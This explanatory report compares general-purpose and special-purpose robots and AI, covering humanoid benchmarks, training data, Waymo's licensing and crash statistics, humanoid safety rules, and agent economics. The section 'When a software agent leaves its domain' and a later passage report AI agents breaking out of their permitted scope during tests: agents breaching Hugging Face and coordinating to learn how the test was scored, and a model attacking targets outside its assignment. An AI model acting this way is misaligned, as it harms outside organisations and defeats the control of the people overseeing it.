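The second list appeared in Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where he described current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He chose tasks that would expose other weaknesses:

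- Some need speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail or throwing a yo-yo.
- Others need strength and reach, such as making a bed or putting on a fitted sheet. For a duvet cover, the robot has 46 minutes.
- A few need fine control of the fingers, such as separating an egg yolk with the shell or sorting a poker hand while keeping the cards hidden.
- Two are long, namely frying an egg and taking out the trash. Holson did each of them in under five minutes.
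- One needs cooperation. The robot has to carry a coffee table through a door with a person, and the person gets to walk forwards.

More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. In August, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids at the Beijing games had struggled to hammer nails. The tasks on the second list probably require something that more demonstrations of the usual kind can't easily provide, since robots did most of the first list in three and a half months and the second had already lasted twice as long. Companies may instead have lost interest in the contest, because customers pay for packed boxes rather than yo-yo tricks.

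Limited memory is one likely weakness. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep track of up to 15 minutes of events by summarizing them in text. That is long enough for any single task on Holson's list except perhaps the duvet, but Adcock's test of doing the laundry in an unfamiliar home takes several hours.

Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI thinks robotics companies should build skills lasting five or ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general AI companies. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that once robots can perform dexterous acts reliably, the AI needed to chain them together will already exist, and that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. His argument depends heavily on that reliability, and a success rate of 52% falls short of it. Understanding AI also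 doubts that planning and action separate so neatly, because people often change their plans after learning something from the work itself, as when someone assembling a bed frame finds that a screw is missing and has to rethink the remaining steps.

### New products and new rooms

Holson's contest tests whether one model can learn many tasks, but not whether the robot can do them elsewhere. In Scientific American, Holson warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data. The original sock took about eight hours of recordings, so handling most socks might take 80 hours, and handling them in most bedrooms 800.

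Galbot had to train its robot at a pharmaceutical warehouse in China to pick up each new product, which a human worker could do without training. The Understanding AI article describes a visit to the warehouse in May 2026, when the robot was taking boxes off a shelf one at a time and putting them in a chute for delivery workers. Each item took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast.

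In the terms of the break-even model, Galbot's customers pay a small setup cost repeatedly. This weakens the main selling point of a general-purpose robot, its ability to switch to new work cheaply. Understanding AI makes the related point that companies can already get a robot to do almost any one job with enough effort, but where that effort makes economic sense, conventional automation is usually already doing the job. A learned model therefore has to succeed at the jobs that change too often for conventional automation, which are the jobs that need generalisation most.

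Some results are more encouraging. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π0.5, a model designed to work in places that were not in its training data. According to *pi models*, it could do household tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes in new homes, and a version trained in 104 locations did as well as one trained in the test homes. If so, training in many places can replace training where the robot will work, at least for tidying up. The later π0.6 fully assembled a cardboard box 20% of the time without fine-tuning for the task, while earlier models never did. That rate is much too low for a factory, but it is the figure to watch because it measures what the model can do before anyone records new demonstrations of the task.

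### Where the training data could come from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no such supply of data. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than even the largest language models (quoted in Scientific American). His estimate counts the child's raw sensory data, nearly all of it visual and much of it repetitive, so it probably exaggerates the shortage.

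Companies are now making recordings specifically to train robots, and Hindustan Times describes several methods. AgiBot opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai in 2024, where people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Asimov, a startup in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors during their normal working day and sometimes offers to cover an employee's entire salary. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three hours are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. A competitor, Tau Robotics, charges $60 an hour and sends a humanoid to clean.

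Asimov's prices suggest that variety in its recordings is worth more than additional hours. The company makes its first visit to a kitchen for free but charges for the second, even though both visits produce the same number of hours of recordings.

Recording many hours of data is fairly cheap. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost $300,000. If Holson is right that each step towards generalisation takes ten times more data, three further steps would raise that to $300 million, which a company valued in the tens of billions could afford. These figures exclude the robots, failed recordings and access to enough different kitchens, which could easily cost more than the wages.

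A fleet of robots could collect data while earning money. William Shi, who runs AgiBot's European business, says scale is the better solution in the long run, because every robot the company sells gathers more data. If the software isn't ready, a person can operate the robot remotely through the difficult parts, and the robot learns from those too. A Californian robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube adds content.

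Measured in hours of video, that claim looks wrong. Working around the clock, 10,000 robots would record about 167 hours of experience a minute. Journalists usually put YouTube's uploads at more than 500 hours a minute, a figure that is several years old and probably now too low. The robots would match that figure only if each recorded with three cameras. But the executive may have meant useful data, in which case the claim is plausible. Very little of YouTube shows hands at work from close up, and none of it includes the joint positions and motor commands that a robot needs. In one hour, the same fleet would match the 10,000 hours of data used to train Physical Intelligence's first model.

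But a fleet mostly records the work its customers pay for. Ten thousand robots moving totes or greeting theme park visitors would soon produce an enormous number of nearly identical recordings. A humanoid maker that wants varied data has to place its robots in many kinds of work before they are good at any of them, or pay to collect the data itself.

### Should a humanoid copy human movements?

Humanoids may have an advantage here because they can learn from examples of people. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that large collections of recorded human activity can ease the data shortage for humanoids, and that most other robots can't use them. This is probably the best technical argument for putting general software in a human-shaped body.

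A construction study from October 2026 suggests that the advantage is smaller than it looks. In *Beyond Human-Derived Motion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an adult-sized Unitree humanoid pick up and stack a block in two ways. For the first, they used a phone with a depth sensor to film a person with construction experience, then converted the person's arm angles into angles for the robot's arms. For the second, they calculated which joint angles would put the robot's hands at the same four points and joined them with smooth movements. During these movements, the robot stayed in a half squat that a person would find tiring.

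| Measure | Copied human motion | Robot-specific motion |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 25.03 seconds | 12.87 seconds |
| Distance the block travelled | 4.33 metres | 0.92 metres |
| Mechanical work by the arms | 247.3 joules | 58.7 joules |

Both methods reached all four points in each of three trials. The robot-specific motion was faster because it took a more direct path, while the copied motion lifted the block high and kept returning to the place where the robot had picked it up. The difference did not come from higher joint speeds, which Chang and colleagues capped at half the robot's maximum, below the peaks in the human demonstration.

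The study used only one demonstrator and one simple sequence, and its energy figures leave out the legs, which had to hold the squat. The comparison also favors the robot-specific motion, because the researchers designed it by hand for a block of known size at known positions. Nobody could do that in advance for a messy room. A model trained on hundreds of demonstrations might also avoid some of the detours that one person makes.

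Even so, the result fits a sensible division of labor, in which the robot learns from recordings of people what has to happen and works out its own way of moving. If robots will learn from people this way, a human shape matters less. A machine with three arms could also learn from a recording that the block goes on top of the stack. Physical Intelligence has reported that as its models get larger, they begin to benefit from videos of people. The robots in its household tests have grippers, so humanoids may not be the only robots that benefit from these recordings.

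### General software in special-purpose bodies

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separates software from body even further. A vision-language-action model has learned from robots, whereas Astra can paint when given only control of an arm and video from the robot's point of view, according to Hindustan Times. This seems to conflict with Physical Intelligence's comparison, in which the model without robot training failed every task. But that model was probably much weaker than Astra, and its tasks were harder. Painting is easier to learn because a painter can see each stroke and correct it with the next. Astra's painting shows that a very capable general model can work out how to use an unfamiliar arm, but it doesn't yet show that the model could do harder tasks, such as turning a sock inside out.

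If general models continue to improve, buyers can choose the software and the body separately, and the cheapest suitable body will often be a simple one. The laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners already uses a general model for a single job. FedEx is still testing robots for loading trucks, and its chief executive wants machines with "a couple of elbows", according to the newsletter that covered Helix 02. He calls them super humanoids, but an arm with two elbows departs from the human form to suit one job. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, mainly because they don't fall down when they lose power.

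The strongest argument for humanoids is that developers tend to write software for the most common hardware. If every new body needs its own recordings, model developers will concentrate on a few popular bodies, and a humanoid that sells in the millions would get better software than a rare machine built for loading trucks. The size of this advantage depends on how much data a new body needs. At $30 an hour, eight hours of recordings cost $240, which any manufacturer can afford. Ten thousand hours would add $600 to the price of each machine in a production run of 500, which is still tolerable for industrial equipment. A million hours would add $60,000 to each, and then only bodies that sell in large numbers would be worth training, though the popular body could be a pair of arms on wheels rather than a humanoid.

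## Is a system with a narrow task easier to make safe and to license?

Even a robot with all the training data it needs can fail too often to work unsupervised. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. Keeping it at about 90% over 1,000 steps requires 99.99% per step, so a job ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate per step.

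This favours machines whose jobs are short. A parcel robot starts afresh with each parcel, while a robot cooking dinner can carry an early mistake into all the later steps. But the formula probably underestimates how often both succeed. Real failures tend to cluster, since poor lighting may spoil one whole attempt and not affect the next, so more attempts have no failures than the formula predicts. Robots can also correct their own mistakes. If a robot with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

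Failing to finish a job is also much less serious than hurting someone, and robotaxis need help far more often than they injure anyone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports over four million miles and over 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles per ride. Waymo also reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about one per 150,000 rides. In California, its staff help stopped cars about four times per 100 rides. Very roughly, the cars need help 6,000 times for each injury crash, because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop and wait.

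### What a fixed operating domain makes possible

A developer who knows where and when a machine will work can list most of what could go wrong, measure how often it does, and keep the machine away from whatever it handles badly. This is much harder if the owner can ask the machine to do anything. A robot vacuum can fall down the stairs or jam on a cable, while the hazards of a household humanoid include those of every object it can pick up, such as a bread knife or a kettle.

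Showing that a machine rarely fails takes many trials. If it completes n tasks without a failure, a standard rule of thumb is that its true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails at fewer than one task in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 faultless attempts. Figure's robots handled about that many parcels in a day. A robot with 500 different jobs would need 15 million attempts if its record at one job were no guide to the others. A general model may well do many jobs in the same way, which would reduce the number, but the developer would have to demonstrate this.

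California licenses self-driving cars according to their operating domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes two stages. First, the manufacturer tells the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) where its cars are designed to operate, and the DMV decides whether they pose an unreasonable risk there. The commission then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. A company that wants to add territory has to go back to the DMV first.

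The California DMV tightened its rules for driverless cars in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial use. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out.

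Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so an average driver would probably complete 50,000 miles without one. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about two hours. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case and their power to impose limits. Few companies get far through the process. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 have a Californian permit to test with a driver and six have received one to test without.

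### How permission spreads

Waymo's territory in California has grown in four steps. The place names in the last row come from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) and the dates from the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Area | DMV approval of the area | Commission approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before December 2022 filing | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
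| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento | November 2025 | August 2026 |

The approvals have not become faster with practice. The second stage took about two months for Los Angeles and for San José, but almost nine for the latest expansion, although Waymo waited more than two months before filing. San Diego's transit authority objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments had no say. The commission's staff ruled these objections outside the scope of their review. California cities therefore can't veto robotaxis, and a company needs only the state's permission for each new area.

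Texas, which has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, requires less of companies. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 registered there in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. New rules require companies to register and to prepare emergency plans with local police, but an engineer who studies the industry still credits the state's permissive regulations for attracting it. A narrow task makes it possible to write a licence, but the speed of expansion seems to depend at least as much on which authority issues it.

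### How safe robotaxis are

The best independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

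Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to anyone, which made it difficult to compare them with human drivers. The researchers removed duplicate reports, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736. They counted an inflated airbag as reason enough, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. By this count, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

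Some of those judgements could be wrong, but probably not enough of them to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of its driverless crashes to erase the difference. The figures for single cities are less certain, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

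Waymo's own figures cover more miles and give similar results. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| eWeek | 56 million | Suspected serious injury | 85% fewer |
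| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Deaths are harder to judge. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a firm comparison.

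We can't conclude much from this about other companies, because IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. The others don't publish their driverless mileage. Tesla claims on its website that its robotaxis have caused no injuries, but we can't judge their safety without knowing how far they have driven. Counts can also make a company look less safe than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, even though its crash rate per million miles was falling. At its present rate, Waymo should expect two or three injury crashes every week, so it can be in the news constantly even if it is much safer than human drivers.

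### What happens at the edge of the domain

Waymo's comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026. On November 5, three of them drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways within a week, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them. Waymo had already paused these rides in May because of problems with construction zones, and the DMV found that the company's corrections had not worked.

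The failures were serious, but a defined domain made them fairly easy to contain. The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, and Waymo went on carrying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

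School buses are harder to exclude, since they use the same streets as other traffic. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped buses with flashing lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked, because most of the known violations happened after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

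One of those incidents exposed a weakness in remote help. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to federal accident investigators at the NTSB. Waymo's assistants give advice and can't steer. Only a separate team that handles crashes and emergencies can move a stopped car (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Every company questioned in a Senate inquiry claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office cites the bus incident as a reason to doubt this.

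About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for Waymo's fleet, which had 3,000 cars in February 2026, so each was covering about 43 cars. That is close to the 50 robots per supervisor that Edwards considers possible for warehouse machines. One assistant can cover that many cars because most of them need no help most of the time, but not if they all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars shut down in the streets. Stopping is safe for the passengers, but a stopped car can block an ambulance.

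### Why a walking robot can't simply stop

A factory arm has brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off, so an emergency button can cut the power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. The button could instead leave the motors running while the robot stands still or kneels, and then shut it down. But that relies on the balance software, and someone may have pressed the button because that software was faulty.

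Brooks thinks the fall itself is more dangerous than people realise. A robot that starts to tip drives its legs hard to recover. If it recovers, the legs push that energy back into the ground, but if it falls, they accelerate through the air and hit whatever is nearby. Videos of people standing beside small humanoids give false comfort, he argues, because a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and needs eight times the energy. For the fall alone, the increase is steeper still. The energy is

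E = mgh

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. Doubling every length multiplies m by eight and h by two, so E rises sixteenfold.

The problem is less severe than either figure suggests, because real robots are not scaled copies of each other. Unitree's G1 weighs 35 kg, and if its centre of mass is 60 cm up, it falls with about 200 joules. Tesla's Optimus weighs 57 kg, and with a centre of mass at 85 cm it would fall with about 475 joules, or 2.3 times as much, partly because it is light for its size. That is still as much energy as a 10 kg suitcase dropped from almost five metres, not counting any energy from the motors.

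Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A robot 1.7 metres tall that fell straight over would not reach that far, but it might stagger first. Keeping three metres clear on every side takes a circle of 28 square metres, which is more than most living rooms have to spare. A factory can find the space or put up a fence. But Brooks points out that robots were given a human shape so that they could share human spaces. A fence also brings back some of the integration cost that humanoids were supposed to avoid.

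Existing rules for industrial robots mostly assume a machine that stays put when it loses power. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. In a 2025 reply under Brooks's essay, someone writing on behalf of Agility said that regulators already accept robots in separate work areas, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave those areas in an industrial setting. Brooks told readers not to expect it soon. He said that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots that can't fall on anyone when the power fails.

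The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, creates two further difficulties for general-purpose robots. A manufacturer has to assess the risks of the machine's intended use and of any misuse it can reasonably foresee. This is manageable for a palletising arm but harder for a household humanoid, which is intended to do almost everything. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machinery that relies on a self-evolving machine-learning system for a safety function.

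Many makers can avoid the second requirement by pairing a learned model with a simple, conventional safety system. A warehouse robot might use AI to choose its grip and an ordinary laser scanner to stop when someone comes close. This is harder for a biped, because the balance controller that keeps it from falling on people is often a learned network. Lawyers could argue over whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving". If it isn't, the maker may avoid the outside assessment but still has to show that the robot is safe.

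### When a software agent leaves its domain

A software agent doesn't fall over when someone switches it off. Its operating domain is the set of computers, accounts and networks it has permission to use. In 2026 several agents went beyond those limits.

The largest case came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, which had set up its tests incorrectly.

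These failures differ in kind from Waymo's. A robotaxi that enters a closed lane has misread the road, whereas an agent with a goal and a wide choice of actions may find that the quickest way to reach the goal is to exceed its permissions. A list of known hazards is less useful against such an agent, because it can find methods that nobody listed. Switching it off is also too late if it has already copied or deleted something.

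In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company made this decision itself, whereas a regulator took Waymo off California's freeways. OpenAI held back the whole model because no single kind of task accounted for the problem. It can restrict some uses, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, but a learned refusal is a weaker barrier than a map that a Waymo car can't edit.

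### Are general models better at handling surprises?

Supporters of general AI can fairly reply that Waymo's cars failed because they were too narrow. Most people would recognise a flooded road or a closed lane at once. Waymo also recalled its software in November 2026 over how it responded to police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision that preceded this recall. The car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. A model with a broad understanding of the world might have guessed that the officer was still there. The more places a narrow machine works in, the more rare events it will meet, and its developers can't list them all in advance.

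But general intelligence doesn't guarantee safety either. The remote assistant who misjudged the school bus was a person, and five other vehicles also passed it. More capable models don't necessarily keep to their limits better, either. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with some safeguards switched off, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

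A company can also put a general model inside a machine with a narrow licence. A robotaxi could use one to interpret hand signals or recognise floodwater while simpler software handled the map, the speed limit and the emergency brake. The regulator would still know where the car could go, and the company could still collect crash statistics for one job. A general model seems more likely to make narrow machines safer than to make an open-ended licence acceptable.

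### How much safety slows each kind

Robotaxis have already been through most of the delay. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. Expanding to a new area in California now takes months, and in Texas it can take less. Freeways and bad weather could hold up parts of the service for a year or more without stopping the rest. Small machines such as robot vacuums hardly face this problem, since they are too light and slow to do much harm.

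For humanoids, the delay depends on whether people are nearby. Safety requirements barely delay a robot that works behind a fence, where it competes with ordinary automation on cost. The Agility estimate would put the first approvals for use around trained workers in about late 2027, and Brooks's doubts make a later date more likely. Approval for homes should take several years longer, because they contain children and pets and have no safety officer. A two-armed robot on a stable wheeled base could be approved sooner, which is another reason to expect that successful general-purpose robots won't have legs.

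Software agents face the shortest delays because no American regulator has to approve them separately for each kind of office, even though their failures in 2026 were arguably the hardest to predict. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost an upgrade but already had GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model that OpenAI had begun releasing less than four weeks earlier. The delays could quickly grow longer if an agent caused serious damage outside a test, since Waymo lost freeway access over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

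## Will general software agents displace narrow AI and outpace physical machines?

Because software agents face so few regulatory delays, they could take over a lot of office work while humanoids still lack a safety standard. It is less clear whether companies would buy one general agent that handles whatever comes up or dozens of narrow programs that each do one thing. AI researchers were debating this well before either kind of product worked well.

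### Bounded services or general agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop into many services. He started from how engineers make AI systems rather than from what a mind is like. As developers automate more of the steps in AI research, new systems arrive faster, and no single system needs to be able to rewrite itself. Eventually, these services together cover every task people want done, including developing more services. An agent is then one product among many. Drexler titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can.

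One of Drexler's examples is a translation service that could become better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate. It might need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but Drexler had no objection to that, since a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge.

Gwern, an independent researcher who publishes under that name, reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool in his sense only supplies information, as Google Maps does, while an agent acts on it. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve a tool's suggestions becomes the slowest step. If software does a fraction p of the work, then even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

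1 / (1 − p)

If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a human, improving the program can at most double its overall speed. The human can also make the results worse. In chess contests between teams that combined people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A program that can choose which examples to learn from, how long to spend on a question and what to look up will get more out of the same data and computing power. Similarly, an experiment that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer subjects than one with a fixed size.

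He adds what he calls a trivial proof: an agent that takes no actions is just a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly hadn't learned this. The proof also doesn't account for price, and a cheap translation program may be good enough.

Gwern and Drexler were both partly right. General models now do jobs that used to need separate programs. One model can transcribe a recording, translate the transcript and write a script to file it. Developers have also made models more active, much as Gwern expected, and many models now use more computation on harder questions. But most of the knowledge in these models still comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to how Gwern thought tools learn. Companies mostly sell these models as Drexler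 described, as a metered service that customers use for particular tasks.

Agents haven't made narrow software obsolete either. In a test of freelance work described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. The agent operated these programs in place of a person, and a second agent played a demanding client and criticized the results. That looks a lot like Drexler's division of labor, except that one general model can be both worker and critic.

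Gwern's argument also doesn't support humanlike agents over narrow machines, although people sometimes use it that way. He distinguishes tools from agents by how independently they act, not by how many jobs they can do. He writes that people don't want good directions from Google Maps but want to arrive without driving. A robotaxi gives them that, even though driving is the only job it can do.

### The Turing Trap

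Many companies aim to replace whole workers, even though narrow systems can also act independently. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, offers an explanation. He argues that AI that imitates workers makes them easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power, while AI that lets people do things nobody could do before keeps them necessary and often creates more value. Incentives still favor imitation, he argues, because human performance gives researchers an obvious target, firms can see in advance which wages they would save, and the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from labor.

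The argument fits humanoids well, since they copy the worker's body as well as the job, whereas a crane lifts loads in a way no person could. But the trap explains only why firms invest in imitation, not whether the imitations will sell. If Brynjolfsson is right that AI that doesn't imitate people is often more valuable, some of the money going into humanlike agents is misspent, and competitors can profit from the mistake.

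The freelance market offers weak evidence that agents are changing jobs as well as removing them. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. If clients were only using agents to replace freelancers, smaller budgets would be more likely. But both companies have an interest in this conclusion, and AI-related projects may be larger for some unrelated reason.

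### What is at stake in the choice

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, estimates how much richer autonomous agents could make an economy. Sytsma compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can also replace them, and companies can make as many copies of an agent as their computers can run. He runs a growth model many times under different assumptions, such as how much computing power each agent needs.

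Agent World grows faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and the median difference is 2.6 points. The average is higher because growth becomes explosive in a minority of runs. In Sytsma's results for 2045, the Agent World economy is three to four times the size of the other. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, and a gap of 2.6 points about 1.7 times. The larger ratio depends heavily on the explosive runs, in some of which Agent World ends up bigger by several orders of magnitude.

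These numbers measure what agents would be worth if they worked. They don't tell us whether agents will win, because the most important difference between the two worlds is an assumption. In models of this family, growth comes from new ideas and ideas come from researchers. In the simplest version, long-run growth is

g = kn

where n is the yearly growth in the number of researchers, and k is smaller the faster good ideas run out. Suppose k is 0.5. If the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, the economy grows by 0.5%. If software agents can do research and their number grows by 20% a year, the economy grows by 10%. Tool World is tied to human population growth by definition, and Sytsma himself calls its slower growth unsurprising. Even so, Tool World grows faster in about 2% of the runs, in which agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

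Agent World also assumes that agents are safe and that switching to them costs little. Sytsma acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound. The comparison is also of limited use for choosing between special-purpose and humanlike machines, because Tool World consists of narrow systems that assist people and Agent World consists of general systems that replace them. A warehouse robot that replaces people at one job fits neither. An economy full of such robots would probably fall somewhere between the two, since it might automate most production and still leave research to humans.

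In the sensitivity results, economies where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce grow at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045, while partial replacement brings much smaller gains. This suggests that most of the gain in this model comes from automating research, which needs software far more than humanoid robots.

### How much computer work agents can do

The broadest public test of agents on paid work is the *Remote Labor Index*. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and accompanying files. After checking and cleaning the data, they kept 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

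In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets the same instructions and files as a human professional. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The newest scores, from July 2026, are much higher.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project |
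|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

A sixfold rise in less than a year is fast, but better models don't account for all of it. The July agents also had more money to spend, up to 24 hours for each project, a graphics processor when needed, and the critic that reviewed their work. With only 240 projects, Fable 5's result is consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 21%. Stronger models have come out since, so today's best agent would probably do better.

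Those spending limits make the agents less of a bargain than they first appear. If Fable 5 always used its full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, because the client also pays for failed attempts. The average freelancer charged $633. The true cost is lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that most projects finish below it, and clients can use agents only for the types of work they do well. But someone also has to check which attempts failed. When the center replaced its human judges with an AI, the AI accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice the share that people accepted.

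The failures are often basic. In the original tests, Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Even an agent that passed might not be able to replace a freelancer, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores to rise along with real usefulness, but they argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score wouldn't mean agents could do the whole job, because the projects are so well defined and self-contained.

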